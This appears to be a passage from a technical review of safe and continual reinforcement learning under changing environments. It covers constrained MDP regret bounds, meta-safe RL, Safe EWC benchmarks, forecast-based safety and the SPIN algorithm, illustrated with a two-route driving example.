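Learners in simpler problems can do this without being told which task has returned. *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2019) studies a problem with no states or budgets, in which a learner picks one of A actions each round and then sees the losses of all of them. A main algorithm keeps a long-term weight for each action, and a small separate algorithm for each action sets a confidence between 0 and 1. The learner plays each action with probability proportional to its weight times its confidence. When an action does badly, its confidence drops, and its later losses have little effect on its weight. When conditions favour the action again, only its confidence has to recover.

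Regret against a sequence of J stretches that uses only n different actions is of order √(K(J ln K + n ln A)), whereas the usual bound has J ln A in place of n ln A. The ln A term, which comes from finding a good action, is counted once for each distinct action instead of once for each stretch. For K = 100,000, J = 100, n = 2 and A = 1,000, this lowers the bound from about 13,600 to 10,800. The gain is modest because the bound still includes a ln K term for every stretch.

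A CMDP agent usually gets feedback only on the actions it takes. The number of actions then multiplies the whole expression under the root, which makes the saving negligible. Zheng and colleagues obtain a real gain only when few actions have non-zero losses. It is unclear whether anyone has proved a similar result for CMDPs.

A second approach keeps a good starting policy instead of separate records. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that arrive one at a time with known boundaries. Within each task, the agent runs M updates of a standard method that improves reward while the constraints hold and reduces cost when they do not. Between tasks, a second algorithm adjusts the starting policy and the step size. In an idealised version, where the agent learns each task's exact optimal policy afterwards, the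 average reward shortfall and the average violation after J tasks are both of order

√((ln J)/J + D²)/√M.

Here D² is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tasks' optimal policies and the best single starting policy. If all tasks have the same optimal policy, D is zero and the bound, unlike any of the restart bounds, shrinks as tasks accumulate, even if the tasks don't get longer.

A shared starting policy helps little when two tasks have quite different solutions. When the roads alternate, the best start takes the fast route two thirds of the time. Its D² is 0.32, against 0.37 for a start that picks each route half the time, so the bound shrinks by only about 8%. This start also exceeds the budget by 0.3 on the first morning of roadworks, twice as much as the even start. Khattar and colleagues' violation guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns after its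 M updates, not violations during those updates. It also averages over tasks, so safe tasks can offset unsafe ones.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) includes retention in its problem definition. The agent's current policy must stay within budget on the current task and every earlier one, and must earn within ε of the optimal reward on each earlier task. In the two-route example, a policy that can't detect the roadworks can meet these conditions only if ε is at least 0.533. This equals the price of insurance, because both require a single policy to be safe on both roads.

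They also tested neural controllers on simulated robots whose tasks change at known times. In one benchmark, a running robot loses and regains a leg every million steps while it has to stay below a speed limit. Plain proximal policy optimisation, which ignores the limit, had a total cost of 7,368. Constrained policy optimisation, a standard safe method, reduced this to 496 but raised normalised forgetting (the reward lost on returning to a task, relative to the range of reward) from 0.24 to 0.59.

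Coursey and colleagues' own method, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the cost from the reward and discourages changes to network weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Its average cost was 393, with a standard deviation larger than that, and its forgetting was 0.18. In a second benchmark, where a robot arm has to work around a coffee mug without tipping it, Safe EWC cut the cost from 112,210 to 25,014. But its success rate was only 14%, compared with 89% for the plain method, so much of the reduction in cost probably came from the arm doing little.

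A fixed penalty on cost has this drawback in the two-route example too. With a penalty of 5 per unit of cost, the fast route is worth 1 − 5 · 0.2 = 0 and the slow route is worth 0.2, so the driver never takes the fast route, even when well within the budget.

Coursey and colleagues conclude that safety and retention are in fundamental tension. Their results for a four-legged robot support this less clearly. A safe method with a Lagrange multiplier had a total cost of 1,010 and almost no forgetting, while the plain method had a total cost of 9,181 and a forgetting score of 0.02. Their forgetting score also uses only reward or success, so it doesn't measure whether a robot forgets its constraint.

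### What outside knowledge buys

If someone announces each switch, the agent can discard its old data and run an algorithm for fixed environments on each task. With Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming method, regret and positive violation are both of order √ℓ per task, or ℓ^{−1/2} per episode, and the agent doesn't need to know B. A driver who starts over when roadworks are announced still exceeds the budget by about 610 over 5,000 trips, because the announcement doesn't include the new cost, but a driver who ignores the roadworks exceeds it by 3,000. For tasks of 500 trips, the excess after starting over is about 195 per task, or 0.39 per trip.

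A known safe policy can remove this excess if it stays strictly within budget in the new task. The agent can then use S-OPS, which mixes in the known policy whenever another policy might be unsafe. With "always slow" as the known policy, the driver stays within budget throughout each task with high probability. Over 5,000 trips, this caution reduces reward by about 130 during roadworks and by about 1,160 when the fast route has a low cost. The driver still needs the announcement, because estimates from the low-cost period would allow "always fast" on the first morning of roadworks.

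An agent loses much less by insuring against a change if it has a forecast that bounds how quickly costs can rise. Suppose the driver knows the fast route's current cost exactly and knows that it can't rise by more than 0.01 per episode. If the cost is 0.2, always going fast is certain to be safe in the next episode, so the driver loses nothing by insuring. If it is 0.9, the driver goes fast with probability 0.3/0.91 instead of 0.3/0.9 and loses 0.003 per trip. Ding and Lavaei's algorithm uses such a forecast to lower its cost estimates, which keeps them optimistic. To stay safe in every episode, the agent would have to raise them instead.

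*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) combines forecasts with a known safe policy. It defines a new policy as safe if, with probability at least 1 − α, it will do no worse than the existing one in a given future episode. This definition has no cost budget. It could suit a medical treatment where the existing policy is a doctor's prescription and the patient's response drifts over time.

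Limits on the change in the environment are too weak for this purpose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a shift of 0.001 in the transition probabilities between episodes can change a policy's value by up to 9.9, when no policy can earn more than 100. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time. Their algorithm, SPIN, works as follows:

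1. It splits the past data into a training set and a test set, and uses the training set to find a promising candidate policy.
2. It estimates how the candidate and the existing policy would have done in each past episode, by reweighting the observed rewards according to how likely each policy was to take the same actions.
3. It fits a curve through these estimates and extends it to the future episode.
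4. It puts a confidence interval around each forecast by randomly flipping the signs of the curve's errors and fitting again many times.
5. It replaces the existing policy only if the candidate's lower limit is above the existing policy's upper limit.

In a simulated recommender system with seasonal changes in taste and a target failure rate of 5%, SPIN chose a worse policy in 4.7% to 6.6% of cases when the environment changed. A similar method that assumed a fixed environment failed in 19.8% of cases at the slowest speed of change and 11.9% at the fastest. It failed less often under fast change because the data were noisier, which widened its confidence intervals and made it keep the existing policy more often. Without any safety test, failure rates were around 40%. These figures are averages over 1,000 parameter settings, so they don't come from careful tuning.

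SPIN's fitted curves can include cycles, so unlike the restart methods, it can anticipate a recurring season. But Chandak and colleagues exclude sudden breaks, such as physical damage to a robot or "a completely new task", so SPIN suits drift but not abrupt changes such as roadworks. Its guarantee is also only relative to the existing policy, so SPIN can keep that policy without breaking the guarantee even if the policy becomes harmful.

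### Assumptions that neural policies do not meet

The guarantees for CMDPs rest on conditions that large neural policies usually fail to meet:

- The environment has few states or known linear features. The four-legged robot observes 105 numbers. Even if each could take only two values, there would be about 4 · 10^31 states, and the task length at which the margin bound becomes informative grows as the square of that number. A network also learns its own features, so they change during training.
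- The agent can put valid confidence intervals around its estimates. In a finite environment, each state and action has its own average, which changes only when the agent visits it. In a network, training on a new task also changes the estimates for states that the agent no longer visits.
- The agent can afford to start again. A reset to the uniform policy loses a little reward on two routes, but a robot that moves its joints at random falls over, and resetting a large network throws away all its earlier training.
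- Tasks are long compared with H. In the coffee-mug benchmark, a task lasts two million steps, or 4,000 episodes of 500 steps. With H = 500, the margin bound would require about 3 · 10^17 episodes per task, even with 10 states, 4 actions and a margin of 1.
- Someone knows the relevant quantities in advance. Depending on the theorem, these include B, B_*, the local variation budgets, the corruption C and the margin γ. The margin must also exist in every task, including ones that nobody has seen yet.
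- The agent observes the true cost. If the measured cost is only a proxy for harm, the theorems bound the proxy.
- The agent does not influence how its tasks change. Dynamic regret takes the sequence of episodes as given, so a recommender system that gradually changes its users' tastes could have low regret in every episode and still have caused the change itself. Chandak and colleagues rule this out explicitly by assuming that past actions don't affect how the environment changes.
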